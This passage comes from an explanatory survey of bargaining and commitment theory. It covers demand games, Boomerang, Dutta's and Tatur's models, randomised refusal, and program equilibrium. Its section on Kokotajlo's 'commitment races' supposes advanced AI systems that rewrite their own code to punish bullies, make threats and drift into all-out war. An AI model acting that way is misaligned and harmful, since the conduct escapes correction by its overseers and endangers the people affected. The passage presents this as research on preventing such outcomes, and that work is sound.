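Commitments that can lapse cause delay rather than lasting deadlock, and the loss depends on how long they hold and how quickly the surplus shrinks. Suppose each side's commitment has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing in any round, independently of the other's. The chance that at least one lapses is then 19 per cent per round, so the parties wait a little over five rounds on average. If the surplus shrinks by 10 per cent each round, about 63 per cent of it is left, on average, when they agree. If it shrinks by 1 per cent each round, about 95 per cent is left.

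Ellingsen and Miettinen also found that the terms become more equal as commitments decay faster. A party that has just lost its commitment can wait for the other's to lapse. If that is likely to happen soon, the first party loses little by waiting, so the other has to leave it a reasonable share. A party can expect more of the surplus if it is more patient, is less averse to risk or has longer-lasting commitments. Durable commitment remains a source of power in this model, as Schelling argued, but both parties lose something in the contest.

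Very weak commitments do little damage. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* shows that as both parties' power to commit shrinks towards zero, every equilibrium approaches the division given by a generalised Nash bargaining solution.

### Commitment races

If the parties can choose when to bind themselves, each has a reason to do it early. Kokotajlo (2019) based a warning about artificial intelligence on this incentive in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", but in an edit dated September 2020 he ranked the problem among the most important things to think about.

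The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists and says they are both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they will give in to a credible threat even if it was made only to exploit them. B is a coward in this sense when it accepts 1 unit out of 100. Concern for reputation normally restrains such agents. For example, even a purely calculating child will not hand over lunch money if doing so invites more bullying tomorrow. But when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little enough, whoever commits first can largely control what the other does.

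Which agent counts as first again depends on what each had learned about the other when it chose, not on which chose earlier in time. An agent that expects to yield to any commitment it learns of therefore has a reason to bind itself before it learns of one. It may even have a reason to avoid thinking for long, if it could work out what the other will do, or if the other can follow its thoughts and act on them. Kokotajlo adds that an agent makes many commitments at once when it makes itself updateless, which roughly means that it settles its policy without regard to what it later learns.

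Two agents that both hurry to commit first may make incompatible commitments. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two advanced AI systems want only to protect themselves from bullying. Each thinks for a while and then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish bullies. One treats a demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

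Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution are both respectable standards, and in the simple division of 100 units both recommend 50–50. Nash's solution picks the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose B has no use for more than 50 units. Nash's solution still gives each party 50. But the most A could gain is 100 and the most B could gain is 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to Nash's, A insists on about 67 and B on 50. Together they demand about 117 units when only 100 are available, and each thinks the other is trying to force an unfair division.

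In the economists' models, the parties know exactly which game they are playing, and they clash because each wants everything. Kokotajlo adds that agents can clash even when each asks only for what it considers fair, because they committed before learning what others consider fair. His argument is verbal and gives no estimate of how often such clashes would occur. He wrote that he was not claiming that they are the default outcome, only that the stakes justify much more work on preventing them.

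Kokotajlo also answered three objections. One was that intelligent agents would see the danger and choose better commitments. He replied that they would weigh the value of further thought, but the wish to influence others would still push them to commit too early. He compared their position to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger part of a growing pot or to let it grow. Both gain if the game goes on, but each wants to stop just before the other does.

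The second objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo pointed out that people find it hard to bind themselves. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and things would have gone badly if she could have committed to it. An AI system might be able to bind itself by altering its own code, and might more easily convince others that it had. Some such systems might be hard to retaliate against or care little about their reputation. Besides, people do threaten and fight each other, especially where there is no government.

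The third objection is that any agent persuaded by "commit now, before the others do" would be persuaded by many other bad arguments for acting in haste, and would be too foolish to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hoped this was true but did not want to rely on it.

### Ways out of the race

Others have since suggested several reasons why agents might avoid the worst outcomes. One is that an extreme demand succeeds against agents that yield to any commitment, but mostly leads to fights with agents that resist exploitation as a matter of policy. An agent that isn't sure which kind it will meet therefore has some reason to be moderate.

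An agent bent on exploiting others can reason in the same way as one that resists exploitation. It may conclude that it will lose bargaining power if it ever compromises, and bind itself not to. When it meets an agent that has bound itself never to accept less than a fair share, neither can back down. The commitment to carry out a costly threat may have been a good bet when the agent made it, even if carrying it out then looks stupid. It remains an open question whether there are enough such agents to matter, and the answer may differ between people and machines.

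An agent might also make the narrower commitment not to think in detail about what hostile agents may demand until it has worked out a good way to bargain. This would give it time to think without learning things that would tempt it to give in. It would then be under much less pressure to commit in ignorance, provided it made this narrower commitment before learning too much about the other agents.

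Some participants find human history reassuring. Societies in which people could bind themselves by oath developed customs for handling oaths, and notions of fairness help people settle disputes. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. The kidnapping example is evidence only that people who would give in can be fairly safe when someone stronger than the kidnappers protects them, and the most powerful agents may have no such protector.

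A more concrete proposal, a protocol called Boomerang, tries to do with rules what a government does by force. Agents publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international registry, that records the time of each one. No commitment binds until a fixed period has passed. Before the period ends, the agent files a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and unseals it afterwards. The party whose period ends later may make its decision depend on the earlier party's, but the earlier party needs the later one's permission to do the same.

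Suppose the period is one minute. A publishes a demand for 80 units, and a second later B, which has not seen it, also publishes a demand for 80. They would be at an impasse without the delay, but it gives each of them most of a minute to notice the conflict. B can file the decision "withdraw if A keeps its commitment", while A files "keep". When they open the sealed decisions, A's commitment stands and B's is withdrawn, so A gets 80 units and B gets the remaining 20.

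The seals are meant to prevent a second race. If A could prove during the minute that it would never withdraw, both parties would hurry to offer such proof. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns of a decision before the deadline cancel the commitment, which gives A a strong reason not to show its decision to B. Another rule lets the later party invite the earlier one to make its decision depend on a new proposal, so they can replace a hasty outcome with one both prefer.

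Boomerang does not make the division fairer. A gets 80 units because it published one second earlier, so at best the protocol breaks the deadlock by restoring the first-mover advantage that Schelling described. B may also refuse to withdraw, hoping that A will back down or that a reputation for ruthlessness will help it later.

The bigger weakness is that the protocol works only if the parties use it. An agent can avoid the delay by binding itself elsewhere, so the delay is useless unless commitments made elsewhere are harder to make or less believable. Other users could punish agents that go outside the protocol, but punishing is a burden that each would prefer to leave to someone else. Parties that already have an advantage in making ruthless commitments would have good reason to oppose the protocol. An agent could even get around the protocol while following its rules, by announcing its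 decision publicly and paying a trusted intermediary to seal and file it. As long as the intermediary keeps the key to the seal secret, nobody can prove what the decision was and cancel the commitment, but everyone who trusts the intermediary will believe the announcement.

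## The view that rival commitments settle on a division

Boomerang tries to prevent deadlock by adding rules. Several economists have found that such rules may be unnecessary, because two parties who can both bind themselves may choose compatible demands. In their models, the division depends mainly on how patient each party is and how much it would lose by backing down, not on who commits first.

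### An uncertain surplus

In 1953 Nash proposed a way to choose among the 101 exact splits in the demand game. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, calls it the "smoothing argument". Nash made the payoffs fall to nothing gradually, rather than suddenly, when the demands exceed the surplus, as if neither party knew exactly how large the surplus was.

Suppose A demands 70 units and B demands 28. Asking for slightly more would gain either side the same small amount if the demands still fit, and would add the same small risk that they don't. But A would lose 70 units if they don't fit, and B only 28. If the risk is just high enough to stop A from asking for more, B can still gain by raising its demand. If it is high enough to stop B, A gains by asking for less.

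Let A demand *x* and B demand *y*. Let *P* be the probability that the surplus covers both demands, and *r* the rate at which *P* falls as the total demand rises. A's average payoff is *xP*. For each small unit A adds to its demand, it gains *P* and loses *xr*, so A has no reason to change its demand only if *P* = *xr*. Likewise, B has no reason to change its demand only if *P* = *yr*. Both conditions hold only if *x* = *y*. If the surplus follows a normal distribution around 100 with a standard deviation of 1, each party demands about 48.8, and the surplus covers both demands more than 99 per cent of the time. As the uncertainty shrinks, both demands approach 50.

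When extra units matter less to a party the more it already has, the same reasoning leads to the Nash bargaining solution.

The argument depends on the risk rising smoothly. If the surplus were equally likely to be any size between 95 and 105, and could not fall outside that range, demands totalling 95 would carry no risk, but the risk would start to climb abruptly above that total. Any split of the 95 units that gave each party at least 10 would then be an equilibrium, so this kind of uncertainty would leave most of the original problem in place.

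### Costs that grow with the concession

In Nash's version, a party can't back down once it has stated its demand. In Abhinay Muthoo's 1996 model, which Dutta summarises, a party can accept less than it demanded, but incurs a penalty that rises with the size of the concession. If the demands clash, the parties divide the surplus according to the Nash bargaining solution, applied to what each would have left after its penalty. In equilibrium nothing is wasted, and a party gets more the faster its own penalty rises. But Muthoo assumed that the parties would settle after a clash, which is part of what a theory of rival commitments should explain.

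Dutta let the parties decide this themselves, in the same two stages as Crawford's model. They state demands, and if these clash, each sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. Unlike in Crawford's model, a party that accepts loses *k* units for every unit by which its demand exceeded that offer, and each knows from the start how much the other would lose by accepting.

Let *k* be 8 for A and 1 for B. If A demands 85 and B demands 25, the total is 10 units too high. If A accepted 75, it would lose 80 for backing down and end up 5 units worse off than with no deal. B could accept 15, lose 10 for backing down and keep 5. So A holds to its demand and B concedes. B would have done better to demand 15 from the start and avoid the loss.

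For this reason, equilibrium demands never add up to more than 100, at least when the parties do not randomise. They never add up to less either, since one party could then ask for more at no risk. The remaining question is which splits of exactly 100 are stable.

If A gets 95 units and B gets 5, B gains by demanding more. If B raises its demand to 13, the total is 8 units too high. B would end up with −3 by conceding, so it is committed to holding out. A would get 87 minus a penalty of 64, which leaves 23, so A concedes. This works because B's share is so small that B can easily ensure it would lose by conceding, while A's share is large enough that A still comes out ahead after conceding.

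In general, suppose A has a share *a*, B has a share *b*, and B raises its demand by *e*.

- B will certainly stick if its cost of conceding exceeds its old share, which means that *e* is greater than *b*/*k*<sub>B</sub>.
- A will then concede if it still has something left afterwards, which means that *e* is less than *a*/(1 + *k*<sub>A</sub>).

B can find such an increase whenever *b*/*k*<sub>B</sub> is smaller than *a*/(1 + *k*<sub>A</sub>), so A's share is safe only if it is at most (1 + *k*<sub>A</sub>)/(1 + *k*<sub>A</sub> + *k*<sub>B</sub>) of the surplus. By the same argument with the roles reversed, A can always get at least *k*<sub>A</sub>/(1 + *k*<sub>A</sub> + *k*<sub>B</sub>).

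| A's cost per unit conceded | B's cost per unit conceded | A's lowest share | A's highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 8 | 1 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| 80 | 10 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
| 800 | 100 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

Multiplying both costs by ten narrows A's range from 10 units to about one. If both costs keep rising in the same proportion, A's share approaches 8/9 of the surplus. In the last row, only A would lose much by backing down, and it takes almost the whole surplus, much as Schelling's house buyer did.

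Announcing a demand first does not help A get more than the range allows. Suppose the costs are 8 for A and 1 for B per unit conceded. If A opens with 99, B can answer with 11. Conceding would leave B with a net loss of 9, so B keeps its demand. A then accepts 89, loses 80 by retreating and keeps 9.

The model relies on an expectation about who backs down after a smaller increase in demand. If B raised its demand from 15 to 20 in an 85–15 split, each party would rather concede than see the talks fail, but would prefer that the other concede. In Dutta's equilibria, the party that raised its demand backs down. If A and B instead expected A to back down, B would gain by raising its demand, and the split would not hold.

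### More than one round

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) extended this to bargaining that can go on indefinitely. If both parties stick to their demands, they start again in the next round with new ones, but the surplus is worth less to them. A party's *discount factor* is the fraction of value left after a one-round delay, so it is close to one for a patient party.

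Games like this usually have many equilibria. Dutta concentrated on those that are *renegotiation-proof*, meaning that the parties never follow a plan when both would do better under another plan they would follow at some other point in the same equilibrium. He argued that this restriction suits negotiators who know each other well. In these equilibria the parties agree at once, and if they are equally patient, the possible shares are the same as in the one-round game.

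Unequal patience shifts the range. Suppose delay costs A 10 per cent of the value each round and B only 5 per cent. With concession costs of 8 and 1, A now gets between 67 and 82 units instead of between 80 and 90. If both costs become very large in the same proportion, the outcome is again unique, and A's share divided by B's is

(*k*<sub>A</sub>/*k*<sub>B</sub>) × (1 − *d*<sub>B</sub>)/(1 − *d*<sub>A</sub>),

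where *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> are the discount factors. In this example the ratio is 8 × ½, or 4, so A gets 80 units.

This limit matches a rule that Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, which differs from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Kalai's rule gives the parties gains in a fixed proportion but does not specify the proportion, which in Dutta's model is determined by patience and concession costs.

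The rule can give very different results from Nash's. In an example that Dutta takes from Kalai, two equally patient parties with equal concession costs divide 100 chips. If each can cash a chip for one dollar, they split the chips evenly. If A can cash its chips for three dollars each, Nash's solution still gives each party 50 chips, but Kalai's gives A 25 and B 75, so each gets 75 dollars. Valuing the chips more reduces A's share because Dutta assumes that A's concession cost depends on how many chips it gives up, not on how much it values them. He has in mind costs that other people impose, such as lost votes and lost face.

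Agreement is less certain between strangers, who may follow a wasteful custom. Dutta also studied equilibria in which a party's choices depend only on the round and the current demands. By his formulas, if both discount factors are 0.9 and the concession costs are 8 and 1, A and B may let six rounds pass before they agree, which destroys 47 per cent of the value. With costs ten times higher, they may let 21 rounds pass and lose 89 per cent. Higher concession costs narrow the range of possible divisions but allow longer delays.

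Dutta's parties can also abandon a demand without penalty once a round has failed. His example is the 1985 to 1988 talks between Canada and the United States over Arctic waters. Canada's public claim to sovereignty left its negotiators little room for compromise in an early round. In a later round they sidestepped the issue, in effect retreating from the earlier demand. In other models, a party incurs a penalty for any final share below its first demand, however late it settles.

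### Taking turns

Patience also determines the division when the parties take turns making offers, the procedure that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982 and Binmore and colleagues studied. Suppose both parties have the discount factor *d*, and whoever makes the offer gets a share *s*. If the other party refuses, it makes the next offer and gets *s* one round later, which is worth *ds* now. The proposer therefore offers *ds* and keeps 1 − *ds*. Since the proposer's share is also *s*, *s* = 1 − *ds*, so the proposer gets 1/(1 + *d*) and the responder gets *d*/(1 + *d*). This gives the split of about 53–47 when *d* is 0.9.

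In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Topi Miettinen and Andrés Perea added commitments that last for one round. Before each offer, both parties simultaneously choose a minimum share, then each sees the other's choice. A higher minimum costs slightly more. The party that responds to the first offer gets the larger share.

A gains nothing by setting a minimum, because it can already choose what to offer. It would pay for the commitment and then make the same offer. B, however, can set its minimum so high that A only just prefers to meet it. If there is one round and refusal leaves both with nothing, B binds itself to accept no less than 100 and gets everything, apart from the cost of committing. (A is assumed to agree when it is indifferent.)

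With many possible rounds, A can refuse to meet B's minimum and become the responder in the next round. If the responder's share is *s*, waiting is worth *ds* to A, so B sets its minimum at 1 − *ds*. This is the same equation as Rubinstein's, but here the responder gets the larger share. When commitments cost almost nothing and *d* is 0.9, A gets 47.4 units and B gets 52.6. If a commitment costs 1 per cent of the share it protects, A gets 47.1 and B gets 52.9, of which B spends about half a unit on committing. The parties agree immediately, so the only waste is the cost of committing.

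If the parties can commit only before the first offer, B does even better. If A refuses B's demand, A has to wait for a round of ordinary bargaining in which B proposes, and that is worth only 42.6 units to A now. B can therefore take 57.4.

Miettinen and Perea call this a second-mover advantage because B responds to A's offer, but B is the first to bind itself. The result therefore fits Schelling's argument better than the name suggests, except that B's advantage is small when both parties are patient and the bargaining can continue.

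The parties also have to know the order of offers. If B might be the proposer in the current round, A also has a reason to set a minimum, and their commitments can conflict.

### Commitments that rarely bind

Tatur's model has a buyer and a seller, but it also works for A and B dividing 100 units. Each states a demand and tries to commit to it. The commitment device usually fails, but with a small probability it works and the party cannot retreat. A party whose device fails can insist on its demand or compromise. Neither party can see whether the other's device worked. If both compromise, they settle at a point between their demands.

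Suppose each party has a 5 per cent chance of being bound, and two compromising parties meet halfway. In equilibrium, each demands 52.5 per cent of the total and compromises unless it is bound. They usually settle at 50–50, and they fail to agree only if both are bound, which happens 1 time in 400. As the chance of being bound shrinks, each party's demand moves closer to half.

A party that asks for much more than this makes the other less willing to compromise. If A demanded 70, B could insist on 52.5, and A would then accept 47.5 unless it was bound. A therefore loses more than it gains by opening with a greedy demand.

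The terms depend on the ratio between the parties' chances of being bound, even when both chances are tiny. If the parties care only about how many units they each receive and would meet halfway, A gets two thirds of the surplus when it is twice as likely as B to be bound. With no chance of commitment, any division could be an equilibrium, so even a very unreliable commitment device can help settle the bargain.

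Skill at haggling has the opposite effect. Suppose that when both sides compromise, the final price lies 60 per cent of the way from the seller's proposal to the buyer's. These terms favour the buyer, which makes compromise more attractive to the buyer and allows the seller to open with a higher price. If the two are equally likely to be bound and value money in the same way, the buyer ends up with only 40 per cent of the gain from trade.

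Tatur uses German wage talks in 2015 to illustrate the usual pattern of incompatible opening positions followed by a compromise. The union IG Metall demanded a 5.5 per cent rise, employers offered 2.2 per cent, and they settled on 3.4 per cent. These figures don't show that either side's chance of being bound determined the size of the settlement.

### When one deal sets a precedent

Business partners often bargain with each other repeatedly, as do political parties. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models two bargainers who divide a new surplus in every period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to demanding at least half. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they reached. If their commitments clash, they lose that period's surplus.

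When earlier agreements have no effect on this fallback division, Pei finds that the parties never commit to demanding less than the whole surplus, as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model. But when each agreement becomes the next fallback, a party that gives way today may have to give way for a long time. Pei shows that if the parties are patient and the direct loss from committing is small, there are equilibria in which both commit to demanding half in almost every period.

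If B is sure to commit to half, A can stay flexible, avoid the cost of committing, and still get half. But if A is likely to stay flexible, B will be tempted to demand everything and set a profitable precedent. The parties therefore randomise, and the small risk of a demand for everything gives each a reason to pay to commit to half.

That risk can be small under Pei's equations. Suppose a party's satisfaction is the square root of the share it gets, its discount factor is 0.99, and making a commitment reduces its satisfaction by 1 per cent of what it would get from having everything. When the last division was equal, each party commits to half about 97.6 per cent of the time, stays flexible 2.4 per cent of the time, and demands everything about once in 7,000 periods.

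The result shows that such equilibria exist but doesn't guarantee that the parties will reach one. Pei notes that the same game also has wasteful equilibria. If one party demands everything while the other is flexible, the lopsided division can persist.

### Certain and permanent commitments

Rival commitments can also be compatible when they never fail or expire, but their compatibility does not determine the division. In *Bilateral commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2009) studied games in which two players can gradually rule out some of their own actions before choosing from the rest. They characterised the outcomes that the players can reach this way, and found that a longer commitment process does not change which outcomes are possible. In some games, both players can do better than in any Nash equilibrium of the original game.

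Their framework can be applied to the demand game. Suppose A rules out every demand below 60 and B rules out every demand below 40, at no cost. They then divide the surplus 60–40. Neither could have gained by binding itself differently, because the other's minimum would still have held. But the same reasoning supports any other pair of minimums that adds up to the whole surplus, such as 70–30 or 50–50. Each commitment stops the other party from taking more, but the parties' circumstances don't explain why they settled on these particular minimums.

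### What separates these results from deadlock

The clearest difference is that a greedier demand gives the other party more reason to resist in the models of Dutta and Tatur, but not in Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model.

This can prevent a deadlock. Suppose A and B both demand 100 in Dutta's one-round game, where backing down costs A 8 and B 1 for each unit conceded. Neither will concede, so both get nothing. If A had demanded 49 instead, B would have conceded, because B would receive 51, lose 49 for backing down and keep 2. If B's commitment had been unbreakable, the lower demand would have gained A nothing.

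How long commitments last also matters. Miettinen and Perea warn that their efficient result would disappear if commitments carried over into later rounds. But short commitments aren't enough to prevent conflict. In Pei's model, commitments last a single period, and the parties still demand everything when past agreements set no precedent.

Conflict can be rare even under secrecy. In Crawford's model, the parties clash when neither knows how much the other would lose by backing down. Neither party in Tatur's model knows whether the other is bound, but they rarely clash because they are rarely bound.

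The most important assumption may be that small concessions carry small penalties. This is reasonable for a minister who loses a few votes for each point conceded, but not for Schelling's house buyer, who forfeits $5,000 whether he exceeds his limit by one dollar or by a thousand. Someone who can arrange such a bet can make even the smallest concession prohibitively expensive, so Dutta's limits on what a party can demand no longer apply.

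## The view that the other party can refuse by policy

The house buyer's bet works only if the seller gives in. The first-mover argument assumes he will, because it assumes the second party accepts any deal that is better than none. Suppose the buyer knows that this seller rejects every price below $17,500, even if that means keeping the house. A bet that holds the buyer to $16,000 would then only prevent the purchase, so he has no reason to make it.

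Several writers on decision theory and artificial intelligence have concluded that B can protect itself in this way without binding itself first. B needs a policy for answering demands, and A needs to know the policy before it chooses a demand.

### Why B would keep to the policy

The simplest policy in the division of 100 units is to accept any share of 50 or more and refuse anything less. If A knows that B will follow it, A's best demand is 50. But the policy fails Selten's test, just as B's plan to refuse offers below 40 did. Once A has demanded 80, B gains 20 units by abandoning the policy. B could sign a bond to hold itself to the policy, but then B would be the first mover, using Schelling's tactic.

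Supporters of the policy reply that B needs no bond if it is an *updateless* agent. Such an agent works out which policy would have been best to have from the start, allowing for how others respond to that policy, and follows it even when another action would be better given what it has just learned. If B would take 20 units when A demands 80, A has a reason to demand 80, or even 99. An updateless B therefore refuses, although it gives up 20 units in the case at hand. Supporters group this approach with a few similar ones under the name *logical decision theory*.

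A contributor to *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recommends refusing lopsided offers but admits that nobody yet has the mathematical framework to prove the theorems behind the advice. For now, the case for the policy rests mostly on worked examples.

### Refusing some of the time

Flat refusal causes large losses when the parties honestly disagree about what is fair. If A thinks it deserves 55 of 100 units and B thinks a 50–50 split is fair, both get nothing, although they are only five units apart.

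Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a more flexible rule. An agent may accept a bargain it considers unfair, as long as the other side also does worse than it would have under the bargain the agent considers fair. In his example, two agents would get 12 points each from the deal the first considers fair, and 8 each without a deal. The second thinks 11 for the first and 13 for itself would be fair. If the first accepts that, it rewards others for adjusting their idea of fairness in their own favour. But it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other. The second then gets less than 12, so it gains nothing by holding out, and both still do better than 8.

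*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalised the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. Neither version explains where the standard of fairness comes from. Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" definition of a fair outcome and asked how an agent should use it.

When the parties are dividing 100 units, B can refuse unfair demands at random, often enough that A does worse than it would by asking for a fair share. Yudkowsky described this method in a later work of fiction, and Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) applied it to threats and ultimatums in general. Suppose 50–50 is fair and A demands 80. If B accepts with a probability just under 50/80, or 62.5 per cent, A averages slightly less than the 50 units it would have got by asking for an even split. B averages just under 12.5.

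In general, if A demands *x*, B accepts with a probability just under 50/*x*. The table gives the limits that B must stay slightly below.

| A's demand | Chance that B accepts | A's average | B's average | Average loss to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 55 | 90.9% | 50 | 40.9 | 9.1 |
| 60 | 83.3% | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 99 | 50.5% | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |

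When the parties honestly disagree over five units, they now fail to reach a deal only about one time in eleven. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems went to war because one insisted on about 67 units and the other considered 50 fair. If the second system had used this method of refusing at random, they would have reached a deal about three times in four.

B has to stay below these limits because at the limit A loses nothing by being greedy. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, made in response to Yudkowsky, has this weakness. Under it, each party receives what the other considers its fair share. If A thinks 60–40 is fair and B thinks 50–50 is, A gets 50, B gets 40, and 10 units go to waste. But A would get 50 no matter what split it claimed was fair, so it could push B's share down without reducing its own. Yudkowsky's schedule makes greedier demands slightly worse for A. If B goes one percentage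 point below the limit for a demand of 60, two for 70 and three for 80, A averages 49.4, 48.6 and 47.6 units.

B can accept more often when A loses more from a failure to agree. If A's payoff without a deal is *d*, B can accept a demand for *x* with probability at most (50 − *d*)/(*x* − *d*). For example, if A would lose 50 units without a deal, *d* is −50 and B can accept a demand for 80 up to 77 per cent of the time.

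Samin gives a more extreme case, based on the game of Chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. If they crash, each loses 100. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2. If the other driver has instead committed to going straight, Samin advises swerving 97 per cent of the time. The other driver then averages 1.85, which is less than the coin toss would have given. The driver who follows this advice loses about 4 on average, compared with 1 for always swerving and 100 for never swerving.

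The calculation requires B to know what A stands to gain and lose. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about this never to give in, which brings back the drawback of flat refusal.

It also assumes that A makes only one offer. If A can try again, it might demand 90 first and 50 if B refuses. B accepts the first demand about 56 per cent of the time, so A averages 72 units and B only 28. B could prevent this by always refusing the first offer, or by refusing every later offer too. But A may have a good reason to improve its offer, such as learning that its alternatives are worse than it thought. B can't always tell this from a tactic, and if it refuses in both cases, it will miss deals that would have benefited both sides.

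### What the policy costs

Suppose A has already bound itself to 80 without considering how B would respond. B would get 20 units by accepting. Under its policy of refusing at random, B averages 12.5 units, which is 7.5 fewer, and gains nothing in return in this encounter. If B always refused, it would lose all 20.

B's expected loss from refusing at random is never very large. It peaks at about 8.6 units, when A demands 71. When A demands 99, it is only half a unit, because B would get almost nothing by accepting.

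Whether B should accept this loss depends on which parties it expects to meet. Suppose some parties learn B's policy and choose the demand that suits them best, while the rest are bound to demand 80 whatever B does.

| B's policy | B's average against parties that adjust | B's average against parties bound to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any positive share | 1 | 20 |
| Refuse anything below 50 | 50 | 0 |
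| Refuse at random | 50 | 12.5 |

Random refusal does better for B than accepting everything if more than about 13 per cent of the other parties adjust to B's policy. For flat refusal, the threshold is about 29 per cent. If nobody adjusts, B does best by accepting everything.

These figures favour B because they assume that A is the one who adjusts. A reader of Samin objected that A has the same reason as B to choose a policy that ignores the other's, which is a familiar problem in commitment races. The reader granted that cooperation among the targets of threats, for example, might favour B, but thought that other factors might favour A.

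This objection seems right but not decisive. A policy of refusal is itself a kind of commitment, and it protects B only if A responds to it. Supporters have to explain why A would respond to B's policy rather than B to A's commitment. One possible reason is that 50–50 is easier to agree on than any other division, so two parties who each expect the other to be stubborn will at least insist on the same split. But this depends on the parties being in similar positions and seeing the situation the same way.

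### Programs that read each other

A and B might avoid the question of who adapts to whom if each could make its commitment depend on the other's. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) showed how this could work without circularity. Each player submits a computer program that can read the text of the other's program and then chooses an action for that player.

He began with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate. A player who submits anything else causes the other's program to defect, and gets at most the payoff from mutual defection. Neither player can gain by changing its program, so the two programs form a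 Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which Tennenholtz calls a *program equilibrium*.

The same device works in the Nash demand game. Suppose A and B both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, demand 70 for A and 30 for B. Otherwise, demand 100." They divide the units 70–30. If B submits a different program to get more than 30, A's program demands 100 and B gets nothing.

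Exact matching makes this fragile, because a program with an extra space, or the same instructions in a different order, would count as different. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". They study programs that run the opponent's program and respond to its behaviour, so that they treat two programs that behave identically the same way.

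### The commitment folk theorem

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended the idea to commitment devices in general, including contracts, advertisements and hired agents. Each player chooses a device, which determines that player's action based on the other player's device.

A device must respond to the other device, not to the action that the other device selects. Suppose two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues therefore require every device to specify a definite action for each device it might face.

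In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorcing couple can behave cooperatively or aggressively, with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse can gain by switching. Either spouse can also choose not to hire a lawyer and act alone, without revealing in advance what he or she will do.

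Their theorem covers every finite two-player game. Under the theorem, a single set of voluntary devices can produce, in equilibrium, every *individually rational* average payoff that the players could reach together. Individually rational means that neither player gets less than it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff. The name comes from similar results about repeated games, which economists call folk theorems because many knew of them before anyone published a proof.

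The players can reach some of these payoffs only by randomising together. In another of their examples, each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both relinquish, each gets 0. Tossing a shared coin to decide who relinquishes would give each player an average of 5. If they randomised separately, they would sometimes both fight or both relinquish, and the best equal average would be 3.125.

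Kalai and colleagues let the players create the shared coin themselves. Each picks a number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the result is below 0.5, A fights and B relinquishes. Otherwise, they do the reverse. If B picks its number uniformly at random, every result is equally likely whatever A picks, so A can't bias the outcome. Likewise, B can't bias it if A picks uniformly at random. If a player's device specifies a different scheme, both devices switch to the punishment actions the players chose, which here means both fight.

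### Why the indeterminacy returns

These results show that conditional commitment can support any division in the demand game, so they don't determine which one the parties will reach. Either party can hold the other to zero by demanding all 100 units, which makes every division individually rational. The program that divides the units 70–30 would work equally well if it specified 50–50 or 99–1. It would even work with 10–10, which wastes 80 units, because a party that tried to get more would get nothing.

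Deadlock is still possible. If A submits the 70–30 program and B submits the 50–50 version, the texts don't match, so both programs demand 100 and both parties get nothing, even though each offered to cooperate on its own terms.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledged that their equilibria require a high degree of coordination because there are so many. They imagined a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The two would be unlikely to pick the same contract without talking. Kalai and colleagues thought that even non-binding talk would make agreement fairly likely, as it does in ordinary sales. But talking about which contract to sign is itself bargaining, and the theorem does not determine which one the buyer and seller will choose.

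The order of moves could determine whether conditional commitments remove the first mover's advantage. If A submits its program first and B can read it before writing its own, A can submit a program that demands 99 if B's program demands 1, and 100 otherwise. B's best reply is to demand 1. Conditional commitments therefore remove the advantage only if the parties submit them at the same time or B is willing to refuse.

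### A model without equilibrium

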